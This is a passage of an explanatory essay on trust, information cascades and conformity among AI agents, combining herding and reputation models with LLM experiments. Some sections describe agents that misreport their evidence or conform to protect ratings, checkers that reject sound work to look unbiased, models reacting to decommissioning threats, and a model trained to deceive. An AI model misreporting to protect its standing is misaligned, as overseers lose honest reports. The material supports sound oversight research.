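A listener that can't check outcomes can still learn about a peer's reliability by comparing its reports with those of other peers. Suppose the listener has no opinion on whether the patch works, and three peers examine it independently, each equally likely to be accurate or a guesser. Two say it works and the third says it doesn't. The first two reports raise the listener's belief that the patch works to 0.84, and the third report then lowers its belief that the third peer is accurate from 0.5 to 0.31.

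Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested whether language models do this unprompted. In each episode, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts, which were scripts rather than models, each reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts relevant to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

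Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies. One trusted every scout and averaged all the reports. The other permanently ignored the lying scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models closed more of the gap between these policies, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. On the route decisions, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

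The task favoured the listener in some respects, since honest scouts outnumbered the liar three to one and the liar followed a script, so it could not adapt to what the listener believed. Anthropic scored decisions, so a bad choice could mean either that the model failed to spot the liar or that it spotted the liar and used its reports anyway. A listener can also be too suspicious, which Anthropic tested separately with groups in which one agent held the decisive facts.

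Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can recognize a reliable peer by asking them to pick the most reliable of four from a history of interactions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a much harder set, leading models scored above 85%, but two small Qwen models scored only 40% to 52.5%, where guessing would give 25%. One likely reason is that a model that can't answer the questions itself is less able to check its peers' answers.

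### Peers that err together

Comparing sources works only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose an overseer with no opinion of its own hears three peers agree, each of which is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the overseer's confidence should be 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%. If the peers are copies that always err together, the second and third reports add nothing, and its confidence should be 80%. If they answer as one on a quarter of questions and independently on the rest, its confidence should be 91%.

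Copies of one model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Agents with different instructions and histories would presumably vary more.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into a number of independent votes:

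k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Legal questions produced a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

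An overseer can't assume that models from different companies are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had disclosed any link. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so agreement among strong checkers may be less informative than their individual scores suggest.

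Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if their errors are identical. Replacing one checker with a more distinctive one may not lower this rate if the new checker makes more errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%.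 With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, one can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both say yes to both questions, they share an error. The test can't catch two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the truth.

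Bayes' rule can handle all of this if the prior includes the chance that copies share a flaw, so that one copy's failure lowers the agent's estimate of the others' reliability. The beta rule does not make this adjustment when it keeps separate counts for each agent, and neither does any version of PBE that requires independent types.

### Agents that start from different priors

The calculations so far took the prior as given, and most game-theoretic models assume that all players share the same prior. This common-prior assumption lets each agent work out what the others will conclude from the same evidence. Without a shared prior, agents can draw different conclusions from the same report, just as different beliefs about reliability led to different verdicts in the pneumonia review.

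Economists usually justify the assumption of a shared prior by arguing that agents with enough shared experience will come to agree. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that this justification is weak when agents are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Suppose two agents watch a peer test the same program repeatedly, and the peer raises an alarm in 60% of tests. One agent thinks this alarm rate is four times as likely if the program is flawed. The other thinks it is four times as likely if the program is sound, because it suspects that the peer tends to raise alarms over harmless quirks. If both start with a 50% belief that the program is flawed, the first ends at 80% and the second at 20%. More tests don't bring them closer to agreement, because the tests only confirm the 60% rate.

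Acemoglu and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small amount of this uncertainty can be enough for lasting disagreement. This can happen if the probability the agents give to unlikely alarm rates tails off slowly, but not if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution. The agents may also agree closely for a long time before they diverge, so a designer can't assume that beliefs that converge in testing will stay close.

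Different priors also make a peer's opinion harder to use, because the opinion mixes the peer's evidence with its prior. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) expresses the resulting noise as 1/π + 1/(π²v), where π is the precision of the peer's evidence and v is how precisely the listener knows the peer's prior. A well-informed stranger with π = 4 and v = 0.1 has a noise of 0.875. A less informed but familiar peer with π = 2 and v = 1 has a noise of 0.75, so it is the better one to ask. Consulting a peer also teaches the listener about that peer's prior, so listeners in the model may settle on a few sources and stop consulting others who know more. If a peer reported its evidence instead of its conclusion, the second term would disappear.

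Differences in priors matter most when agents work for different parties. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that such agents cannot be expected to share priors unless their developers coordinate, and illustrates the danger with a threat. Suppose the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It gives in if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be genuine. If the threatening agent believes the target puts this chance at 30%, but the target puts it at 10%, the agent commits to its threat, the target refuses, and both get their worst outcome. With a common prior, the agent would have known whether the target would give in, and would not have made a threat that would fail.

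The post suggests that developers agree on how to compute a prior from data that all their agents can see, at least for high-stakes encounters. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work, because the target would gain by understating how seriously it took the threat. A commenter objected that the problem arises only when agents don't know whom they are dealing with, since developers who knew could align the priors in advance. That is easiest for an organisation that deploys all of its own checkers. It can give them the same prior from the start, but they will then all share any mistake in it.

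## How agents that reason correctly reach groupthink

A designer could remove every source of error discussed so far, so that the agents share an accurate prior, know how reliable their peers are, and make independent mistakes. The agents could still settle on a wrong answer while most of them hold evidence against it, and each could be reasoning correctly when it goes along with the others.

### Kinds of agreement

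The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in 1972 with a study of foreign-policy fiascoes. In his account, the members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop examining alternatives and keep their doubts to themselves. The broader definition used so far leaves out this motive, which is hard to attribute to software.

Say five agents approve a software patch one after another. There are several ways this could happen:

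- In conformity, an agent moves towards the group's answer for any reason at all. It may defer to the others' evidence, want to look reliable, or simply be suggestible.
- In herding, a run of agents make the same choice because earlier agents made it. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, call herding optimal when the earlier choices are better evidence than the agent's own, and suboptimal when copying lowers the agent's expected payoff.
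- An information cascade is optimal herding in which no evidence the next agent is likely to receive could change its choice.
- In a justified consensus, the agents tested the patch independently and all found that it works, or they pooled their evidence and it pointed one way.

The overseer sees five approvals in every case. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) proposes a practical test that counts a cascade as present when earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. This test distinguishes copying from independent judgement, but it doesn't show whether the copying was rational. To determine that, one has to work out what a rational agent would do.

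### Two matching choices

Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published the first models of rational herding in 1992. In a simple version, a patch is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each agent privately runs a test that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and then approves or rejects the patch. It gets 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if not. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) works out what happens if an agent follows its own test whenever the evidence is evenly balanced.

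The first agent follows its test. If the second agent's test agrees with the first verdict, the second agent gives the same verdict. If the test disagrees, the two results cancel out, the probability returns to 50%, and the second agent follows its own test. Either way, the first two verdicts reveal the first two test results.

Now suppose both agents approved. Before looking at its own test, the third agent believes the patch is sound with probability

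0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

If its own test then fails, this drops to

0.7² × 0.3 ÷ (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.70

The third agent should therefore approve whatever its test shows. Its verdict then carries no information, so the fourth agent faces the same calculation and also approves, as does every agent after it. If the first two agents had disagreed, their verdicts would have cancelled out and the third agent would have been in the position of the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one verdict leads the other by two.

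Each pair of agents that starts from an even position is right together with probability 0.49, wrong together with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. The cascade is wrong with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155. For tests with accuracy p, the probability that it is right is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)²)

On average, only about 3.4 test results influence the outcome, however many agents there are. If eleven agents ran the same tests and voted without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority would be wrong 7.8% of the time. With five agents, the majority would be wrong 16.3% of the time, so an endless line of rational agents does only slightly better than five independent voters.

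An overseer who sees eleven approvals in a row and treats them as independent will be more than 99.99% sure that the patch is sound, while one who knows the agents' strategies will be 84.5% sure, because nine of the approvals add no information.

### Why PBE permits the cascade

Both conditions of PBE hold here. Each agent acts once, and its payoff depends only on its own verdict, so sequential rationality only requires it to pick the verdict that is more likely to be right. For this reason, *A Framework for Studying Decentralized Bayesian Learning with Strategic Agents* (Vasal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) describes finding the PBE of such games as a one-shot optimisation. The beliefs are also consistent, because they follow from Bayes' rule and the agents' strategies, and they account for the fact that verdicts after the second are uninformative.

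A rejection by the third agent would be off-path. The others might treat it as a slip, which leaves their belief at 0.845, or as a sign that the third agent's test failed, which lowers it to 0.70. The second interpretation would stop the cascade and benefit later agents. But the third agent gains nothing from their success, and rejecting would cut its own chance of being right from 70% to 30%. The equilibrium therefore survives under any off-path belief. The intuitive criterion can't rule it out either, because no response from the others would make a rejection worthwhile.

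Unlike in the game with test records, a designer cannot pick a better equilibrium here. If agents follow their own tests when the evidence is balanced, this is the only way play can go. If they copy the previous agent instead, the result is also a PBE, but a worse one, because everyone repeats the first agent's verdict and the whole group is wrong 30% of the time.

Cascades can also form when agents act repeatedly. Vasal and Anastasopoulos study a team whose members repeatedly decide whether to invest, based on their beliefs about everyone's costs. Each member eventually learns its own cost perfectly, yet at some point the members almost surely stop learning about each other.

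### How cascades break

A single published test result can break a long cascade. Suppose a hundred agents have approved the patch, and someone then publishes one more failed test of the same 70% accuracy. The shared belief falls from 0.845 to 0.70, because the last 98 approvals added no evidence. An agent whose own test also failed now has a belief of 0.50, so it follows its test and rejects.

Private evidence can also break a cascade if it is strong enough. Two approvals make the odds that the patch is sound about 5.4 to 1, and a 70% test shifts those odds by a factor of only 2.3. A test that is right 95% of the time shifts them by a factor of 19, so an agent that saw one fail would reject the patch. But if some agents have such tests, every further approval suggests that none of those tests failed. The shared belief that the patch is sound then keeps rising until even a failed 95% test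 can't overturn it.

Only private evidence that can be arbitrarily strong solves the problem completely. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) explains that, when there are two possible answers, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that agents with such evidence eventually choose correctly, while agents whose evidence is limited in strength may herd permanently on the wrong answer. An agent that can reproduce a bug or check a formal proof has evidence of nearly unlimited strength, unlike one that can only give an impression of the code.

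Chen shows that when there are more than two possible answers, the starting prior can decide whether a group learns or herds. The available choices matter too. In one example, investors should buy an asset if it is undervalued, or if it is overvalued and they can ride the bubble, but not if it is fairly priced. Their private estimates can provide overwhelming evidence that the price is wrong but never that it is fair, so they may all keep buying even when it is fair. If investors can also sell a small amount, which is best when the asset is overvalued, they learn the right action from any starting prior.

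Richer reports, with probabilities instead of verdicts, would also help the agents reviewing the patch. The third agent would report 0.93 after a passed test and 0.70 after a failed one. Later agents could then work out the test result, so no cascade would start. This only works if the agents report their probabilities accurately.

A simpler remedy is to hide the early choices. If the first ten agents can't see each other's verdicts and the eleventh sees all ten, the eleventh is wrong 7.8% of the time, the same as a majority vote. The first ten are each wrong 30% of the time, but that doesn't matter to an overseer who acts only on the last verdict. Haddadan and Gao get a similar effect in a model where agents compare pairs of items and herd on individual comparisons. A few "stubborn" agents, which always report their own evidence, make it possible to find the top items despite the herding.

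### Whether knowing peers' reliability helps

The agents in the basic example already know exactly how accurate their peers are, so better beliefs about reliability can't prevent that cascade. When accuracy varies between agents, such beliefs can make a wrong cascade much less likely. Suppose half the agents have tests that are right 90% of the time and half have tests that are right 50% of the time. If nobody knows who is who, they treat every verdict as 70% accurate, and the cascade is wrong 15.5% of the time, as before. If everyone knows, they ignore the agents who are only guessing, and a cascade starts when one verdict leads by two among the accurate agents. That cascade is wrong only 1.2% of the time.

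Knowing who is reliable can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first agent is right 90% of the time and all the others 70%. If the others know this, they copy the first agent regardless of their own tests, and the group is wrong 10% of the time. If they believe the first agent is no better than they are, the second agent follows its own test, and the group eventually settles on the wrong answer only 8.3% of the time. Knowing helps the second agent, because copying the first cuts its error rate from 30% to 10%. But later agents do worse, because the second agent's choice no longer tells them anything about its test.

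The order of speaking therefore matters as much as beliefs about reliability. If the expert went third, its own failed test would outweigh the two earlier approvals, because the test carries odds of 9 to 1 and the approvals together carry 5.4 to 1. All three verdicts would still be informative.

### Herding in language models

A rational agent copies earlier choices if and only if they outweigh its own evidence. Hansen and Lee tested four language models in nearly the same game as above. The newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, its price stayed at 50, and each agent got a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The agents traded in turn and could see earlier trades.

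The agents followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been optimal in about a third of them. Hansen and Lee had a model classify the agents' written explanations, and in nearly two thirds of these the agent calculated the asset's value from its private signal alone. This violates belief consistency, because the agents left out what the earlier trades revealed. But it also kept their trades informative, which helped the group.

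When the prompt told the models that herding was optimal, they herded in 44% of all decisions, out of the 51% in which it was the best choice. This shows they can follow advice but doesn't show they can work out when to defer. Their behaviour also depended on irrelevant details. In two other versions of the game, where red meant good news and green meant bad, the models traded against both signals in about a quarter of decisions, mostly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time.

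The clearest rational cascades involving language models are ones that researchers built into the system. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) designed agents in which a language model turns text into a simple observation, and a separate program then applies Bayes' rule and chooses the action. They proved that a sequence of such agents enters a cascade in finite time, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations. The cascade comes from the program that applies Bayes' rule, so it is little evidence of how a language model would behave by itself.

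The largest herding experiment found the opposite of Hansen and Lee's result. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, using 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without information about the others, and the rest were split into 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents. Agents in every world saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and in half of the worlds the list was also sorted by that number.

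Hashemi and colleagues measured how far recommendations diverged from those of agents that chose independently. Their measure sums p × log(p ÷ q) over all songs, where p is a song's share of recommendations in the world with visible counts and q is its share in the independent one. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people had when only the counts were visible, and about four times as far when the list was also sorted. Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 and 3.2 times as far as reasoning models.

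Early choices also had a lasting effect. The table shows how well a song's appeal to independent agents and its share among the first 30 agents in the same world each predicted its popularity. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction. The appeal figures cover all recommendations in a world, and the early-choice figures only those made after the first 30 agents.

| Group | Counts shown: appeal | Counts shown: first 30 | Sorted list: appeal | Sorted list: first 30 |
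|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity came closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. The models did not consistently correct in this way, and the average change in the sorted worlds was close to zero.

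This is strong evidence of herding, but it doesn't show whether the herding was rational. The songs had no correct ranking and the agents had no payoff, so there is no optimal choice to compare theirs with. The agents' failure to self-correct doesn't show that the herding was irrational, because a rational cascade doesn't correct itself either. The comparison with people is also loose, since people listened to the music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. More capable models herded less, and newer models have since overtaken all 13, so current models may herd less on this task.

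Hashemi and colleagues review other studies that point more clearly to mere conformity. Models conform more when they are uncertain, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. But they also conform more when their peers sound confident, which is consistent with the rule only if confident peers are more often right. Wrong peers also mislead models into changing their answers more often than right peers correct them.

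Some apparent conformity is harder to judge. In the medical groups that Nguyen and colleagues studied, agents outvoted two to one usually switched to the majority's answer, whether or not their own answer was right. If all three agents were equally accurate and made independent errors, switching would always be rational, but an overseer would be wrong to count the switched vote as new evidence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that large models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. It treats this as a cascade, but copies of a model that share errors could agree as often without seeing each other's answers.

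Limited attention can produce herding without any reasoning about evidence. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) models agents that average the opinions they read but give most weight to prominent peers. If attention is narrow enough, the group is at most as accurate as eight independent agents, regardless of its size. Wide attention removes this limit, but the group makes full use of everyone's evidence only if influence runs both ways and all agents have the same number of connections. If agent i has dᵢ connections, the group is as accurate as (Σdᵢ)² ÷ Σdᵢ² independent agents. For example, if nine of ten agents are connected only to the tenth, the group is as accurate as 3.6 independent agents. The model's agents would violate belief consistency, because they never discount opinions that come from the same source.

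### Evidence that nobody mentions

Agents in the cascade can't show each other their tests. Groups of language models usually can exchange evidence, but that may not be enough for them to reach the right answer. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study human groups that can exchange evidence. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while facts each known to only one member would together reveal the right one. In a meta-analysis cited by *Consilience* (2026), human groups spent much more time on the facts everyone already knew, and were less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

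*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 tasks in which the relevant facts were divided among several agents. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill, but only one knows that an upstream dam is about to release water towards the bridge that leads to another destination. Across all tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

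The groups failed mostly because agents didn't share what they knew. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time. When the software made each agent disclose everything at the start, this rose to 92.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. GPT-4.1 groups still reached 80% under a milder rule that required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

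This is groupthink in the broad sense, but it isn't a rational cascade. The agents had the same goal, their peers used new facts when they heard them, and mentioning a fact took almost no effort. An agent that kept quiet was passing up an easy improvement, which sequential rationality doesn't allow. Nobody had told the agents that their information differed, which might excuse their silence. But when Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents this on three tasks, accuracy rose from 23% to only 37%.

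Anthropic ran hidden-profile tasks with newer models. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other Claude models, although single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, a majority would choose the right option 31% of the time.

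### Why one level of trust is not enough

These groups would have done better if agents had given more weight to a lone peer with new information, whereas the listeners in Anthropic's lying scout experiment needed to give less weight to one of their sources. Anthropic concludes that no general level of suspicion can fix both problems, because any change that helps with one makes the other worse.

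In the pneumonia review, the same objection was enough to reject the diagnosis if its source was 50% likely to be accurate, but not if the source was 10% likely to be. So an agent that trusts every peer equally will either defer to unreliable peers or ignore reliable ones.

Li and colleagues saw something similar when they told one agent in a group of four to be adversarial. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89% to 31%.

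Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how well models resisted wrong peers and how readily they accepted correction from right ones. Across three sets of questions, six methods for reducing conformity generally improved one at the expense of the other, and so did an instruction that Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid this trade-off. The peers followed scripts and each model answered in a single pass, so a longer discussion might give different results.

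Mythos 5 did best both at resisting the lying scout on route decisions and at finding the hidden answer, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit on what agents can do. Hashemi and colleagues report Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity on questions whose answers a model could derive, but not on harder questions or ones that required recall. Hussain and Nielbo therefore recommend giving agents a way to check the answer instead of another instruction to stand firm. Anthropic looks to human institutions for ways to make trust conditional. A court, for example, discounts testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protects a lone witness.

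## Why a reputation for reliability discourages dissent

The agents in a cascade had no reason to misreport their test results, so letting them share those results would have prevented the cascade. Sharing results can fail once agents know that their peers are rating them, which means forming beliefs about their reliability, and that a good rating brings influence or reward. An agent that wants a good rating may misreport its evidence.

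### Giving the expected answer to look accurate

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, set out the argument for a single expert. It rests on these premises:

- Experts receive private signals about the truth, and abler experts receive better signals.
- They don't know how able they are.
- They can say anything at no cost, and nobody can verify what signal they received.
- An evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and updates the expert's rating by Bayes' rule.
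- Experts care only about this rating.

Suppose the expected answer to a question is right with probability 0.9, and each agent privately checks it. Half the agents are accurate, with checks that are right 90% of the time. The other half are guessers, whose checks are right 50% of the time. No agent knows which kind it is, and raters assume every report is honest.

If the raters never learn the truth, they can judge an agent only by how likely an accurate agent and a guesser each are to give the same report. An accurate agent would give the expected answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a guesser with probability 0.5. The expected answer therefore earns a rating of 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5) = 0.621, and the contrary answer earns 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5) = 0.265. Every agent gets a higher rating by giving the expected answer, whatever its check showed.

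Revealing the truth afterwards doesn't fix this. An agent that proves right gets a rating of 0.643, and one that proves wrong gets 0.167. But an agent whose check contradicts the expected answer still thinks that answer is right with probability 0.794, because checks are only 70% accurate on average. It expects a rating of 0.794 × 0.643 + 0.206 × 0.167 = 0.545 from conforming and 0.206 × 0.643 + 0.794 × 0.167 = 0.265 from dissenting, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

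Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, in this kind of example, honesty can be an equilibrium only if the prior probability of the expected answer is no higher than the agents' average accuracy, here 0.7. If the prior is higher, reports carry no information in any equilibrium. Raters who understand this learn nothing from the reports, so every rating stays at 0.5 and agents don't benefit from conforming.

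When agents conform, the overseer loses information it could have used. One honest dissent would not change its decision, since the expected answer would still be 79% likely to be right. But if five agents reported honestly and the overseer rejected the expected answer whenever at least four dissented, it would reject 53% of wrong expected answers and only 3% of right ones, whereas it would catch no wrong answers if all five conformed.

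Asking for finer reports, such as probabilities, does not restore full honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, fully honest reporting is almost never an equilibrium. Agents that know their own ability report more honestly, because dissent can then show confidence. In one equilibrium of the example, accurate agents always report their checks, while guessers with a contrary check report it about 27% of the time and otherwise conform.

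### Agreeing with a peer to look accurate

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) presented the original model of reputational herding in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. They argued that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore what they know to protect their reputations. In the model, one manager decides whether to invest, and a second sees that decision before making their own. Each is either smart, with an informative signal, or dumb, with a worthless one, and neither knows which. Employers see both decisions and how profitable investing was, and the managers care only about how smart they seem.

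Scharfstein and Stein added the premise that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreement then suggests that at least one manager is dumb, so the second copies the first. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this premise is needed only in a special case. Suppose the expected answer has a prior probability of 60% and agents are 70% accurate on average. The first agent reports honestly. If it gives the expected answer, the shared belief in that answer rises to 78%, above the 70% limit, and the second agent conforms whatever its own check showed.

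In the special case where the prior is exactly 50%, the first report moves the shared belief to 70%. A second agent whose own check disagrees would be indifferent between reporting its result and copying the first report, but shared mistakes between the agents make it favour copying. This extra pressure to copy could matter for language models, since more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

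Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that reputational herding and an information cascade can produce identical choices. An overseer who sees only the choices may therefore not know whether agents are deferring to evidence or protecting their ratings.

### Rejecting good work to look unbiased

Agents may also want to avoid looking biased. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser receives a noisy signal and advises a decision-maker on two separate questions, one after the other. A good adviser has the same aims as the decision-maker, while a bad one always pushes in the same, commonly known direction. The truth comes out after each decision. The good adviser cares about its reputation only because a better reputation gives its next piece of advice more weight.

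On the second question, an adviser has no future rating to protect, so a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one recommends its favoured option. On the first question, if advice carries any information, bad advisers must recommend that option more often than good ones do. Recommending it therefore lowers an adviser's rating, even if the recommendation proves right.

Suppose again that the checker is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise approves everything, but that an honest checker judges work correctly only 90% of the time. If the checker approves work that turns out to be sound, its rating falls to 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.78. If it rejects the same work, its rating rises to 1, even though the rejection was wrong. A well-meaning checker that cares enough about its later influence will therefore reject work it believes is sound. The more often it does this, the less the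 overseer learns from its rejections. Morris proves that if the second question matters enough, advice on the first carries no information.

Advisers may still be worth rating, because ratings can also restrain bad advisers and help identify them. Morris finds that either the benefits or the harm can dominate. The result depends on everyone knowing which way a bad adviser leans. In a version with two possible signals and bad advisers that might lean either way, good advisers can always tell the truth in equilibrium. Honesty is also more likely if a good adviser values telling the truth for its own sake.

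### Do language models care about their ratings?

All three arguments assume that agents prefer higher ratings. This is plausible for a manager with a career, but less so for a language model. In an ordinary deployment, a peer's low opinion doesn't change the model's weights and may not outlast the conversation. Hashemi and colleagues found strong herding in an experiment without ratings, so conformity alone is not evidence that a model prefers higher ratings.

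Training could lead a model to protect its reputation. If its reward depends on how other models rate its reports, training will reinforce whatever raises those ratings. Prompts could have a similar effect by telling an agent that low-rated peers lose their vote. The language-model sellers that Agrawal and colleagues studied set higher asking prices after a message threatened them with decommissioning, so stated consequences can affect what models do. An agent whose goal spans many cases might also protect its rating because it needs influence later, as in Morris's model.

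Selection could produce the same behaviour even if no agent cares about ratings. Suppose an organisation keeps the agents that are right most often and replaces the rest. In the example with the 0.9 prior, an agent that always gives the expected answer is right 90% of the time, as often as an accurate agent that reports what its checks find. Over many rounds, the organisation would remove the honest guessers and keep the conformists. Scoring each agent separately on cases where the expected answer was right and cases where it was wrong would reveal the conformists.

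### Paying for informative reports

A designer who controls an agent's reward can base it on the information the agent provides instead of on how reliable the agent looks. If the truth eventually comes out, the designer can use a proper scoring rule, which sets the reward from the probabilities the agent states so that the agent expects the highest reward when it states what it believes. For example, when there are two possible answers, the reward can be 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability the agent gave to the correct answer.

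Under this rule, an agent whose check contradicted the expected answer still gives that answer a probability of 0.794, and its expected payment for reporting this is 0.837. If it pretends that its check supported the answer, it has to report 0.955, and its expected payment falls to 0.811. Honesty therefore raises the expected payment by only 0.026, while conforming raises the agent's expected rating by 0.28. If the agent values a point of rating as much as a point of payment, the designer must multiply the payment by about eleven to make honesty worthwhile.

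When nobody learns the truth, peer prediction scores an agent's report against a peer's report. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage conformity, because an agent whose check contradicts the expected answer still believes an honest peer will give that answer 62% of the time. The original method, published by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, treats the agent's report as a forecast of the peer's. A contrary report implies a 62% chance that the peer gives the expected answer, and a conforming report implies 68%. A proper scoring rule then rewards the more accurate forecast.

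Honest reporting is an equilibrium under this method, but the incentive is weak. With the same scoring rule, an agent with a contrary check gains only 0.004 by reporting it, about a sixth of what it would gain if the truth were later revealed. Kong (2019) notes in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that the designer also has to know the prior and the agents' accuracy.

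Worse, agents can earn more by giving the designer no information. If everyone always gives the expected answer, each agent's report implies a 68% chance that another agent will give that answer, when this is in fact certain. Each agent then earns 0.90, compared with an average of 0.78 for honest agents. No agent would gain by dissenting alone, so always giving the expected answer is also an equilibrium.

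The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, works without the designer knowing the prior. Each agent gives an answer and forecasts how many peers will give each answer. An answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average forecast share, so answers that are more common than the group predicted score well. (Agents also earn points for accurate forecasts.)

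In a large group of honest agents, if the expected answer is wrong, 70% will report against it, although each agent forecasts only 32% or 38%, depending on the result of its own check. An agent whose check contradicts the expected answer therefore expects to score about 0.05 by reporting that result and −0.11 by conforming. The drawbacks are that agents must make forecasts as well as answer, and Prelec's guarantee requires infinitely many participants. Kong describes later versions that work with small groups.

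Peer prediction can also supply the reward for training language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a small model predict one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The second participant's score was the increase in the log probability that the small model gave to the first participant's actual answer. An answer that never varies does not help with this prediction, so it scores zero. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters.

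Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium leaves any agent better off. Their theorems cover agents that deceive alone but not agents that collude.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied peer prediction directly to a group of checkers. One model, the generator, answers questions. Three others, called discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. The procedure has four steps:

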